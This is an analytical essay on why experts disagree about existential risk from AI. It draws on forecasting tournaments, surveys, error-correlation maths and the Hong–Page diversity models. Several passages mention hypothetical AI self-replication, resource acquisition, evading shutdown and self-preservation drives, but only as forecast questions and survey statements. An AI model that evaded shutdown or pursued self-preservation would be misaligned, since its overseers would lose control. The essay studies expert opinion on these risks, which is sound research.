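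This difference can produce a large gap even when both sides use the same figures. Take five independent events, each with a 70 per cent chance. If extinction requires all five, its probability is about 17 per cent. If survival requires all five, the probability of extinction is about 83 per cent. The two calculations multiply the same figures but divide up the future differently. In Hong and Page's terms, this is a difference in perspective, and it is the best sign in the study that the two sides represent the problem differently.

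### What would change their minds

Two people who share an argument and disagree only about its inputs should respond to most news in similar ways. The search for cruxes is therefore a better test of their reasoning than the headline forecasts are. The organisers and participants came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 forecasts and longer on four others. They estimated how likely each event was and how probable they would consider catastrophe if it happened.

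The table gives the median answers for some of the most informative questions. Before participants considered any of them, the median probability estimate was 25 per cent among the concerned and 0.1 per cent among the sceptics.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of event, concerned | Chance of event, sceptics | Catastrophe if it happens, concerned | Catastrophe if it happens, sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
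| Testers find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Two major powers fight a declared war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |

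The question about testers, which named the evaluation group now called METR, did most to bring the sides together. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with Yael, whose estimate was 22.9 per cent, and a sceptic they call Blake, whose estimate was 0.2 per cent. If the testers found these abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5 per cent and Blake would barely move, so the gap would grow to about 30 points. If they did not, Yael would go down to 19.4 per cent and the gap would shrink to about 19 points. Combining the pair's estimates gives the discovery a 22 per cent chance, so the expected gap is about one point, or roughly 5 per cent, smaller than today's 22.7. Most of that reduction comes from Yael's lower estimate if the testers do not find the abilities.

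Attributing the other 95 per cent to different ways of reasoning would be a mistake. Nobody asked participants what they would think if several of these events happened together. What happens by 2030 may also reveal little about 2100. A sceptic whose estimate is 0.1 per cent cannot expect it to move far, whatever her reasoning. If she thought there was more than a 10 per cent chance that her estimate would later exceed 1 per cent, it should already exceed 0.1 per cent.

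Both groups gave a theoretical solution to alignment a 5 per cent chance, but they differed on how much it would lower the risk. The concerned group's median estimate would drop to 2 per cent, while the sceptics' would not change. This is hard to explain if both sides follow the chain of four steps in the earlier table, because a solution should make the second step less likely for everyone. The sceptics may not have been thinking in terms of that chain. A more mundane explanation is that the question let experts chosen by the concerned side decide whether alignment had been solved, and the sceptics did not trust them.

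The question about five alignment researchers supports the duller explanation. Of the nine sceptics who answered it, seven would not change their forecasts at all, and one explained that those researchers "seem to think very differently to me". For each group, the most informative question that would be answered by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The two groups' top five questions otherwise had nothing in common. The concerned group's were mostly about alignment, while the sceptics' were about lethal technology and AI systems caught seeking power.

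Deference to one's own side makes the forecasts harder to interpret. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would be more likely to treat a change of mind by respected colleagues as a sign of new evidence than to simply follow the crowd. Either way, eleven similar forecasts from people who all look to the same five researchers may reflect the reasoning of far fewer than eleven people.

But people on the same side also reasoned differently from one another. Participants in the study considered what it would mean if the world economy grew by more than 15 per cent in some year before 2070. The concerned group's median probability for such growth was 43 per cent and the sceptics' was 2 per cent, and the two groups' ranges did not overlap. Yet the concerned participants split six to five on whether such growth would lower or raise the risk. Some thought it would show that people had learned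 to control very powerful AI, and others thought it would show that dangerous AI was on its way. One would hope to find this kind of disagreement in a group whose members can correct one another.

On other questions the concerned group was more uniform. All its members would worry less after seven of the possible events and more after two others. The sceptics were more mixed, partly because many of them would not change their forecasts.

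### What remained of the gap

Some of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought it likely that AI would outperform people at more than 95 per cent of economically important mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90 per cent among the sceptics and 88 per cent among the concerned. But the concerned group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Several sceptics thought that machines would be slow to master physical work, or that a long tail of important tasks would still need people.

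Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, which included the loss of half the human population and a collapse in well-being as well as extinction:

| Period | Concerned median | Sceptics' median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |

Over the thousand years, the groups' forecasts were close, at 40 and 30 per cent. A sceptic who expects the danger to arrive in the 2300s may well accept much of the worried expert's argument and simply think it will take longer. But forecasts for the year 3023 deserve little weight, and the groups' agreement about such a distant date could be a coincidence.

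The study also found deeper differences in outlook. Sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from what happened to large mammals on most continents after a more intelligent species arrived. These starting points lead to very different forecasts, but both sides began by looking for a precedent and disagreed only about which one to use. A panel that included both would consider two precedents instead of one, which would be a gain even if everyone handled precedents in the same way.

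The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated. This looks most like a difference in heuristics, since it affects which considerations a person pursues and where she stops. Two readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary gave reasons to doubt this. One objected that the difference is general only if the concerned participants also trust long arguments on other subjects. If they do so only for AI, they may be making an exception for a conclusion they already hold. The other suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, whereas those who expect continuity can point to the record. On that view, people argue in steps because of the position they are defending, and the two groups might swap styles in a debate where the sceptics predicted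 a break and the concerned group expected continuity. The Institute lists whether the difference would persist in other debates as a question for future research.

### Tools and agents

Severin Field's survey of AI experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* appears to show the same division on a larger scale. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 responded. He asked how much they agreed with nine statements drawn from the most common objections in 42 earlier interviews with AI experts. The answers formed two clusters. One is the view that AI is a controllable tool that has no goals of its own and that people can always switch off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. The other is the view that AI is an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself, and that researchers should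 worry about catastrophe.

These are the average answers by profession, where 1 means strong disagreement and 5 strong agreement:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
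| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Safety researchers made up 9.3 per cent of the sample, or about ten people. Only seven of them may have rated the statements, because their average rating for each of the nine statements is a multiple of one-seventh. In that case, at least five of the seven gave the lowest possible rating to the idea that we can always turn AI off. That would be striking agreement, but most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, on which Field carried out the survey.

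The clusters consist of statements, not people. Field linked two statements if the correlation between their answers was at least 0.25. At 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in the other. Such links can arise when respondents are spread evenly between the two outlooks, with few at either end. Many respondents held parts of both outlooks. Since 43 per cent agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20 per cent must have agreed with both statements.

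The professions also differ least on the statement closest to the theoretical argument for danger. Safety researchers were only about a third of a point more convinced than the others that AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, but they were well over a point more opposed to the idea that people can always turn AI off. Academics and people in industry may accept that a machine could resist but still expect humans to win. If so, they disagree with safety researchers about a later step in an argument they share.

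Field relates the two outlooks to a distinction drawn by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. Engineers tend to reason from the faults of existing systems, while people who take a more philosophical approach think about the limits of very advanced ones and are willing to use thought experiments. That resembles the division between the sceptics, who wanted demonstrations, and the concerned participants, who trusted theory. But Field did not ask respondents how they reached their views, so his survey cannot show that each cluster has its own method or that its members reason alike. The six-to-five split over economic growth is a reason to doubt that they do.

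### Unequal knowledge of the arguments

Field suspects that many sceptics don't know the arguments. His main example is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different aims will tend to seek the same means, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. Among all respondents, 63 per cent had at most heard of the idea, and among academics 70 per cent had. Respondents who knew it better were less likely to think catastrophic risks were overstated.

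If unequal knowledge explains the division, the two camps are closer to one kind of problem solver with different knowledge than to two kinds. But the evidence that it does is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in that opinion. Field's description of the link as strong is not justified. Among respondents who knew the concept well, 29 per cent still thought that future AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41 per cent of the others. The safety researchers could account for some of this difference, because they know the field's vocabulary and chose the field partly out of concern.

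Knowing the term is also a poor test of knowing the idea. About half of the respondents agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, so some of those who could not explain "instrumental convergence" must have believed something very similar.

Field tried to test the effect of knowledge directly. He randomly gave each respondent one of four short passages and then asked for their views again. Three of the passages were warnings about technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but none of the passages had a clear effect. He takes this as support for the view that people hold robust and coherent worldviews. But only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 per passage, and each spent less than five minutes reading, so a modest effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

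The adversarial collaboration gave participants much more exposure to the arguments. After weeks of reading and debate, its sceptics could state the case for concern well, yet their median forecast hardly moved, so ignorance cannot explain much of their disagreement. They were an unusual group, though, because the organisers had recruited people whose forecasts were still below 1 per cent after a tournament on these risks. The ordinary researchers in Field's sample had not been through anything similar, and some of them might change their minds if they did. Unequal knowledge may therefore explain a good deal of the disagreement across the profession, but very little of it among the well-informed people likely to end up on a panel.

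### Where experts on both sides look

Interviews show experts' reasoning more directly than probability estimates do. For *Deep limitations?* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer interviewed 25 experts, who disagreed strongly about whether deep learning could lead to machines that match an average adult at the mental tasks needed for work. Optimists tended to stress what larger systems could achieve, while pessimists tended to stress the need for new ideas. Together, the experts named 40 limitations of deep learning.

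Cremer traced much of the dispute to five unresolved research questions about abstraction, generalisation, explanatory models, planning, and learning about causes by intervening in the world. Optimists and pessimists both cited these topics to support their views. That suggests they consider the same questions but expect different answers, much like two forecasters who multiply different probabilities for the same four steps. But the 25 people named 40 limitations between them, and a group that pooled these would probably know of obstacles that no single member had thought of.

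Cremer's interviews took place in 2019 and early 2020, before chatbots changed many researchers' expectations, and they covered what deep learning can do, not whether it will cause a catastrophe. The same method would also suit the question of catastrophe, because an interviewer can find two people who both say 5 per cent for unrelated reasons. A survey of probabilities would count them as agreeing completely.

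## Whether experts make the same mistakes

If experts on AI risk share a blind spot, their forecasts should tend to miss in the same direction on the same questions. Once the answers are known, researchers can calculate how strongly the experts' errors correlate. This error correlation is the nearest measurable counterpart to the shared local optima in Hong and Page's model, since researchers cannot observe where an expert gets stuck.

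Error correlation is easy to confuse with agreement. If the true answer is 100, forecasters who say 10, 30 and 60 disagree a great deal, but all of them are too low, so their average is too low. Nobody could tell from their disagreement alone that they share this error.

### How much error disagreement removes

Scott Page expresses the relation between disagreement and error in an identity that he calls the diversity prediction theorem. The crowd's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the spread of the forecasts:

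(c − y)² = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − y)² − (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − c)²

Here the xᵢ are the n forecasts, c is their average, and y is what happened, which for a yes-or-no event is 1 or 0. The proof starts by writing each error xᵢ − y as (xᵢ − c) + (c − y). Squaring that sum and averaging over the forecasters leaves only the two squared terms, because the differences xᵢ − c add up to zero. The identity therefore holds for any set of numbers, regardless of what the forecasters know.

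Suppose three experts put the chance of an event at 2, 9 and 30 per cent, an average of 13.7 per cent. The table gives rounded figures.

| | If the event happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Average individual squared error | 0.760 | 0.033 |
| Spread | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| Crowd's squared error | 0.745 | 0.019 |

The highest forecast is fifteen times the lowest, but this disagreement removes less than 2 per cent of the error if the event happens. It removes 43 per cent if the event does not happen, though there was little error to begin with. When everyone on a panel gives a low probability, it hardly helps that some are much lower than others.

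Averaging the panel's estimates gives the expert who said 30 per cent only a third of the weight. A government could act on her warning instead, but without the oracle that Landemore describes, it would have to decide to trust her before the event.

A single yes-or-no event also cannot show that forecasters share a bias. Any probability between 0 and 100 per cent is too low if the event happens and too high if it does not, so all the forecasters err in the same direction even if they reasoned independently. Evidence of a shared bias has to come from many such events, or from quantities such as test scores, where forecasts can fall on either side of the truth.

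### How many independent experts a panel is worth

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of sources with related errors is only as informative as some smaller number of independent ones. If n experts are equally accurate and the errors of every pair have the same correlation ρ, the effective number of independent experts is:

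n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

One way to understand the formula is to split each expert's error into a part that all the experts share, which accounts for a fraction ρ of the variance, and an individual part. Averaging n forecasts divides the variance of the individual parts by n but leaves the shared part unchanged. With 80 experts and a ρ of 0.3, the formula gives 80 / 24.7, or about 3.2 independent experts.

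| Experts on the panel | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 30 | 7.7 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| 80 | 9.0 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| No limit | 10.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

The value of 0.3 is only an illustration. Nobody seems to have estimated the error correlation of AI risk experts, and it may well differ between questions about test scores and questions about catastrophes. But the table shows that even a modest correlation makes most of a large panel redundant. At 0.3, going from 10 experts to 80 adds the equivalent of about half an independent expert.

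These 80 experts could still disagree a great deal, since 70 per cent of the variance in each expert's error is specific to that expert. Their disagreement reflects only this individual part. The shared part shifts all their forecasts together, so researchers can detect it only by comparing forecasts with outcomes.

In real panels, some members have more in common than others, which the formula ignores. If 40 experts came from each of two groups, with a correlation of 0.3 inside each group and none between them, the panel would be worth about 6.3 independent experts instead of 3.2. Robin Hogarth showed in 1978 that adding people who lower a group's average correlation can be better than adding the people who are individually most accurate. This resembles Hong and Page's conclusion, although Hogarth's model has no search or local optima.

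### Why experts miss together

In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu (2009) model an expert as someone who weights several pieces of evidence, or cues, and adds them up, with some random error. In this model, five things affect how alike two experts' judgements are. The judgements are more alike if there are more cues, if the cues are correlated with one another, and if the experts weight them similarly. They are less alike if each expert relies heavily on a few cues or makes large random errors.

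The correlation between the cues usually matters most to how closely experts' judgements correlate. Suppose two experts use the same eight cues, with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair of cues. Each expert ranks the cues by importance and weights them in proportion to rank, and random error adds a ninth as much variance to each expert's judgements as the cues do. If the two rankings are unrelated, Broomell and Budescu's formula gives a correlation of about 0.87 between the experts' judgements. If one ranking is the reverse of the other, the correlation is still about 0.85.

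They tested the model on 16 self-described baseball experts from fantasy leagues, who estimated the worth of unnamed players from four or five statistics. In the group with the most closely correlated statistics, the experts' judgements had an average correlation of 0.88, compared with the model's prediction of 0.92. In the group with the least correlated statistics, the average was 0.61, compared with a prediction of 0.60. With so few experts, this is more a demonstration than a strong test. In the two groups in between, the correlations between judgements did not follow the same order as the correlations between statistics, because the number of statistics and the weights the experts gave them also mattered.

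Other studies that Broomell and Budescu cite found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. These figures describe judgements rather than errors, and experts who are all nearly right will also agree closely, so the figures cannot simply replace ρ in the table above. Broomell and Budescu calculated how much agreement the validity of the cues would force by itself, and in their examples the correlation between judges was well above that level.

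Experts who make the same errors therefore don't necessarily share heuristics. AI researchers and superforecasters read about the same new models and look at the same published scores, so they could make the same errors even if they weighed this evidence very differently. These errors would harm a panel's accuracy as much as errors from shared heuristics, but the remedy might differ. Adding people who reason differently about the same evidence would do little, while adding evidence less closely related to what the panel already has could do more.

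But the model assumes that no weight is negative, meaning that experts never read the same cue in opposite directions. That is reasonable for baseball statistics, and probably for forecasts of test scores. The assumption fails for some questions about catastrophe. For example, the concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration disagreed about whether explosive economic growth would lower or raise the risk. News of such growth would move their forecasts in opposite directions, so their errors about catastrophe could be less correlated than their errors about what AI can do.

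### The tournament's first answers

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions from the 2022 tournament whose answers were known by mid-2025. It counts 172 questions in the tournament, apparently because it treats the parts of the original 59 separately. Four of the 38 concerned well-known tests of AI: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects), QuALITY (questions about long texts), and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

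| Test | Probability experts gave to the result | Probability superforecasters gave to the result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated progress on all four. The three scores are the better evidence of a shared error, because forecasts of them could have been too high, whereas any probability below 100 per cent for the olympiad was bound to be too low. Still, the olympiad forecasts show that combining the groups' differing views would have helped little. The experts' probability was almost four times the superforecasters', yet averaging the two would have removed only about a thousandth of the squared error.

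On climate technology, both groups erred in the opposite direction, expecting more progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost 7.50 dollars a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had been 4.50 dollars and the experts' 3.50. By Page's identity, the average squared error of these two forecasts is 12.5, the spread is 0.25, and the squared error of their average is 12.25. If the true cost had been 4 dollars, their average would have been exactly right. Both groups also far overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would take out of the air in 2024. The superforecasters forecast 0.32 million tonnes and the experts 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

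Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. The AI experts' better results may therefore partly reflect a general tendency among specialists to expect rapid progress in their own field. Neither group was clearly more accurate across all the resolved questions. The Forecasting Research Institute found that both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but that individual forecasters did not beat simple rules that predicted either no change or a continuation of current trends.

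The participants did not share all their errors. The median of their forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual performance. If everyone had made the same errors, the median would have been no better than a typical participant's forecast. The median also did slightly better than the no-change rule, though the evidence for this is weak, and it did not beat the rule that extended trends.

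An earlier check shows that one surprise can catch out many forecasters. Jacob Steinhardt (2023) recounts in *AI forecasting two years in* that the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55 per cent in their first round of forecasts. A new system called Minerva had already raised the best score from 7 to 50 per cent in July 2022, which the superforecasters had not predicted. The AI experts gave higher forecasts, possibly because they had heard about Minerva in time. If so, a difference in information, more than in reasoning, could explain why the superforecasters missed and the experts came closer.

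At least one tournament participant cited an earlier post by Steinhardt as a warning not to underestimate future progress. In 2021 Steinhardt had commissioned forecasts of the best MATH score in mid-2022. The prediction was 12.7 per cent, and the actual score was 50.3. Both groups underestimated progress again, although not every forecaster did. In July 2022 Steinhardt and the users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, predicted the MATH and MMLU scores for mid-2023. The results fell comfortably within the range Steinhardt expected, and he judged the Metaculus forecasts slightly better than his own. The information needed for a reasonable forecast was evidently available to outsiders.

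### Whether the accurate participants were more worried

The Forecasting Research Institute compared each participant's accuracy on the resolved short-run questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Accurate forecasters were not reliably more or less worried than inaccurate ones, so short-run accuracy gave a panel little basis for favoring higher or lower risk estimates.

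Neither the worried nor the sceptical can therefore claim that better short-run forecasters tend to agree with them. But this result does not show how far the accurate forecasters disagreed with one another. If all of them had said 2 per cent while the others ranged evenly above and below that figure, the correlation would also have been zero.

The data are also limited, since only 38 questions had answers and only four of those concerned AI. Those four probably count as fewer than four independent tests of the forecasters, because general improvements in language models help with mathematics, exams and reading alike. Clemen and Winkler's formula applies to questions as well as to experts. If the errors on the four questions had a correlation of 0.6, again only as an illustration, they would be worth about 1.4 independent questions.

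### Newer forecasts, too low and too high

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a more recent case from the Institute's panel. In late 2025, members predicted the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33 per cent by the time the Institute published these forecasts.

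The error looks smaller when counted in problems. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15, so GPT-5.2 had solved five when the median expert expected about two. No earlier model had solved more than one, though together they had solved three. The median was too low, but panel members disagreed widely, and the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60 per cent by 2030.

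In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public to forecast the longest software task AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent success by the end of the year, measured by the time the task takes a human expert. The record was then 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. These nearly identical medians are consistent with all three groups extending the same published record. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, which already exceeded the public's forecast and came close to the other two with more than seven months of the year left. The groups disagreed on when AI would manage eight-hour tasks. The superforecasters said 2028 and the experts 2030, whereas in the 2022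 tournament the experts had expected faster AI progress than the superforecasters.

Knowledgeable people do not always expect too little. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey of 421 people, recruited mostly through social media and a newsletter. Most had some experience in AI, though usually five years or less. They were an unusually worried group, and half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They made these forecasts for the end of 2025:

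| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer security | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, use of a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16bn | $30.4bn |
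| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was too high for software repairs and much too high for public concern. Faulty questions may have lowered the SWE-bench score, although Epoch AI doubted this at the time. The forecasts for research and mathematics were almost exactly right. So the underestimates in the tournament and the panel do not reflect a bias shared by everyone who knows about AI. Respondents who expected such machines by 2030 were about as accurate on the five tests as those who expected them later.

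This survey contains direct evidence of shared error. Respondents could give a range that they thought had an 80 per cent chance of containing the answer. If they were well calibrated and erred independently, about 89 of the 111 ranges for revenue should have contained the true figure, give or take about four, but only 64 did. General overconfidence cannot explain this, because 87 per cent of the ranges for SWE-bench Verified contained the right score. Many respondents must have shared an error about revenue in particular.

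Their written reasons suggest how this can happen. Many respondents thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high Cybench scores because these would draw attention to how dangerous their models were. Epoch AI thinks this helped make the forecasts too low. This is the closest the forecasting evidence comes to a shared sticking point, because people made the same wrong assumption and not just similar wrong guesses. However, only a few dozen respondents explained themselves, so nobody knows how many of the others made the same assumption.

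The FrontierMath forecasts show the effect of shared news. Before OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2 to about 25 per cent, the median forecast was about 30 per cent below the eventual result. Afterwards, the median was about 10 per cent above it.

### From test scores to catastrophe

Underestimating AI's progress could lead experts to underestimate its danger. The median expert on the Institute's panel thought a catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely after rapid progress as after slow progress. If those answers are sound, experts who all underestimate the pace of progress will also tend to underestimate the risk, however much they disagree about its size.

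But an AI's ability to win a mathematics medal is at most an early step towards a catastrophe. If the sceptical forecaster in the earlier four-step example became certain that AI far more capable than people would arrive by 2100, her estimate would rise only from 0.09 to 0.1 per cent. It would rise much further only if she changed her mind about the later steps. Test scores provide little evidence about those steps, unless faster progress also leaves people less time to respond.

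Experts could underestimate AI's test scores and overestimate the risk of catastrophe. Respondents to Epoch AI's survey underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern in the same year, so a group's error on one effect of AI is a poor guide to its error on another. The absence of a catastrophe so far is little evidence that experts overestimate the risk, since even the tournament's AI experts mostly thought one was very unlikely before 2030.

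The tournament's next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1 per cent and the experts at 9 per cent. Others concern employment and spending on computer research, which reflect AI's effects on society more directly than benchmark scores do. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about existential risk.

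## Whether likeness among experts would favour a diverse group

Even if AI risk experts reasoned alike, replacing some of them with a more varied set of people would help only if the group gained more from the variety than it lost in skill. The gain was nearly always larger in Hong and Page's simulation, but the simulation used an unusual kind of problem, a circle of random values, in which neighbouring solutions have unrelated values and skill at one problem hardly carries over to another. The result may not hold for problems with more structure.

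### Smoother landscapes

Grim and colleagues tested this by giving random values to only some of the points. With a "smoothing factor" of 3, the computer gives point 1 a random value, moves forward between 1 and 6 points at random, and gives the point it reaches another random value. The values of the points in between change in equal steps from the first value to the second. If point 1 is worth 20 and point 6 is worth 70, points 2 to 5 are worth 30, 40, 50 and 60. With a smoothing factor of x, each move is between 1 and 2x points, or about x on average. A factor of 0 gives the original random circle.

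The table combines their results with those of Holman and colleagues, mostly the same researchers, who smoothed the circle in almost the same way. Skill is the correlation between agents' scores on the two halves of a circle. The next two columns give the share of the nine best agents that had a step length of 1 or 12, over 100 circles.

| Smoothing factor | Skill | Best agents with step 1 | Best agents with step 12 | Better group |
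|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 22% | 27% | Random |
| 1 | 0.78 | 99.9% | 33% | Random |
| 2 | 0.93 | 100% | 62% | Random |
| 3 | 0.95 | 100% | 85% | Random |
| 4 | 0.96 | 99.6% | 96% | Roughly equal |
| 6 | 0.96 | 99.3% | 99.9% | Best |
| 10 | 0.94 | 97% | 100% | Best |

The best agents resemble one another in every row, but for different reasons. On a random circle they share the steps that work there, but different steps work on the next circle, so no step length is common on average. On smoother circles the same steps keep working. An agent with a step of 1 can climb any slope to its top, and a step of 12, the longest available, gives it the best chance of crossing a dip. A step of 2 adds little for an agent that already has a 1, and can take it past a peak. At a factor of 2, almost none of the best agents had a step of 2.

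At factors of about 4 and above, the best agents therefore win as a group, although they are still very alike. Their lead is consistent but tiny. At a factor of 6, the nine best agents averaged 0.760 and the nine random agents 0.756, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Both groups did much worse than on the random circle because smoothing also widens the dips, so a smoother problem is not necessarily easier.

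The random group usually has the right steps. Nine random agents have a step of 1 between them about 92 per cent of the time, and a step of 12 about as often. The group probably loses because some of its other steps lead it up the wrong slope before anyone can use the good ones. If so, extra variety can hurt a group as well as help it, even when every member accepts only improvements.

Which group wins also depends on how many step lengths exist. At a smoothing factor of 8, the best agents win with steps of up to 12, but the random group wins with steps of up to 24. Grim and colleagues offer a very rough "rule of three": the random group does better once the longest step is at least about three times the smoothing factor. They explain this by coverage, meaning how many of the available step lengths a group's members have between them. The best agents keep to a few good steps however many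 there are, so a larger pool leaves them with more untried.

### Turns, proposals and mixed groups

In these results the agents take turns, each starting where the last one got stuck. They can instead all search from the same point, compare what they found, move to the best proposal and search again. Hong and Page reported that the choice made no difference. Grim and colleagues found a large difference on smoothed circles, where comparing proposals removes much of the best agents' advantage when steps of more than 10 are available. This fits the idea that a random group taking turns can go wrong early, since a group that compares proposals can ignore a poor one.

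Small groups favour the best agents. Three random agents have about seven of the twelve step lengths between them, while nine random agents have about eleven, so a small random group has less variety to make up for its members' lower scores. Holman and colleagues found that the best agents win in the vast majority of settings when groups have three members.

Real panels rarely consist entirely of top experts or entirely of people picked at random. In an online supplement, Grim and colleagues tested groups of nine with every mix of best and random agents. They also built a "maximum diversity" group, whose members repeated as few step lengths as possible. When agents took turns and the smoothing factor was above 8, one best agent and eight random ones did better than the maximum diversity group. Adding more of the best agents helped until there were seven or eight, but a group of nine best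 agents did worse than a group with one or two random members.

When the agents compared proposals, mixed groups beat both pure groups at every smoothing factor, and the ideal number of best agents in a group of nine was about three or four. On the original random circle, according to Holman and colleagues, groups whose agents took turns did about as well with up to three of the best agents as with none, and steadily worse with more.

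It is harder to say how much a single expert adds. The supplement's charts set the worst group at each smoothing factor to 0 and the best to 1, so they show how the groups rank but not how far apart they are. Adding the first expert moves a random group a long way up these charts, but at a factor of 6 the pure groups were only 0.004 apart, so a large move on the chart may be a small improvement in the solution. The charts also show the best agents overtaking the random ones between 5 and 6 instead of at 4, which is a reason not to rely on the exact figure.

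### The critics' dilemma

These results seem to pose a dilemma for anyone who uses Hong and Page against experts. Likeness hurts the best performers on a random circle, but they are only lucky, so the result is not about experts. When the circle is smooth, the best performers are experts in a real sense, but they beat the diverse group despite being alike. Grim and colleagues suggest that diversity beats ability only where it is unclear whether the best performers should count as experts.

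The table does not support such a clear division. At a smoothing factor of 1, an agent's score on one half of the circle explains about 61 per cent of the variation in scores on the other half, and at a factor of 3, about 90 per cent. These agents are very alike and meet Holman and colleagues' standard for expertise, yet a random group still beats them. Larger pools of step lengths and the comparison of proposals add many more such cases. Holman and colleagues themselves conclude that diverse groups can beat groups of real experts in some settings.

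Likeness weakens a group of experts even where they outperform a diverse group. Swapping one or two of the nine best agents for random ones improves the group, even though the random agents are individually less skilled. A defender of expert panels can therefore use these models to argue for keeping mostly experts, but not for refusing to add anyone else.

### Disputes over the mathematics

Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, considers Hong and Page's theorem itself trivial, because its random group almost certainly contains every agent, including the best, while its top group contains only copies of the best. She also thinks it is irrelevant to hiring, because employers do not choose among thousands of clones.

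She also objects to the assumption that copies working together do no better than one of them alone. Ten people painting a house would divide up the walls, whereas ten copies of an algorithm would all paint the same one. Romaniega makes the same point with a magic wand that could produce 100 copies of the mathematician Terence Tao, 99 of whom would be useless under the theorem's assumptions. AI risk researchers with identical habits of mind can still read different papers and run different experiments, so likeness should harm a group of people less than it harms a group of the theorem's agents.

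Thompson also showed why the theorem must require different solutions to have different values, a condition missing from the original version. Her counterexample has two middling solutions of equal value. One agent moves from the first to the second, another moves back, and no agent gets from either to the best solution, so the whole group does no better than its best agent alone. Grim and colleagues report that Page's 2007 book had already made an assumption sufficient to fix this problem, and that Page later showed this part of the critique is easy to work around.

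Romaniega found a similar gap in the condition that there is one best agent. Two agents can tie for best even when all solutions have different values and every starting point is equally likely, a case in which Hong and Page wrote that the best agent must be unique. Suppose four solutions are worth 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 and 1. One agent stays at 0.1 and 0.4 but moves from 0.5 to 1. Another moves from 0.1 and 0.4 to 0.5 and stays there. Both average 0.625, and together they always reach the best solution, so no random group can beat them.

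Exact ties like this would be rare, but Romaniega points out that real tests measure ability imprecisely. Several people will usually be too close in ability for a test to rank them, and they may have different strengths. A panel of the apparent best could then include some of the variety that the theorem rules out.

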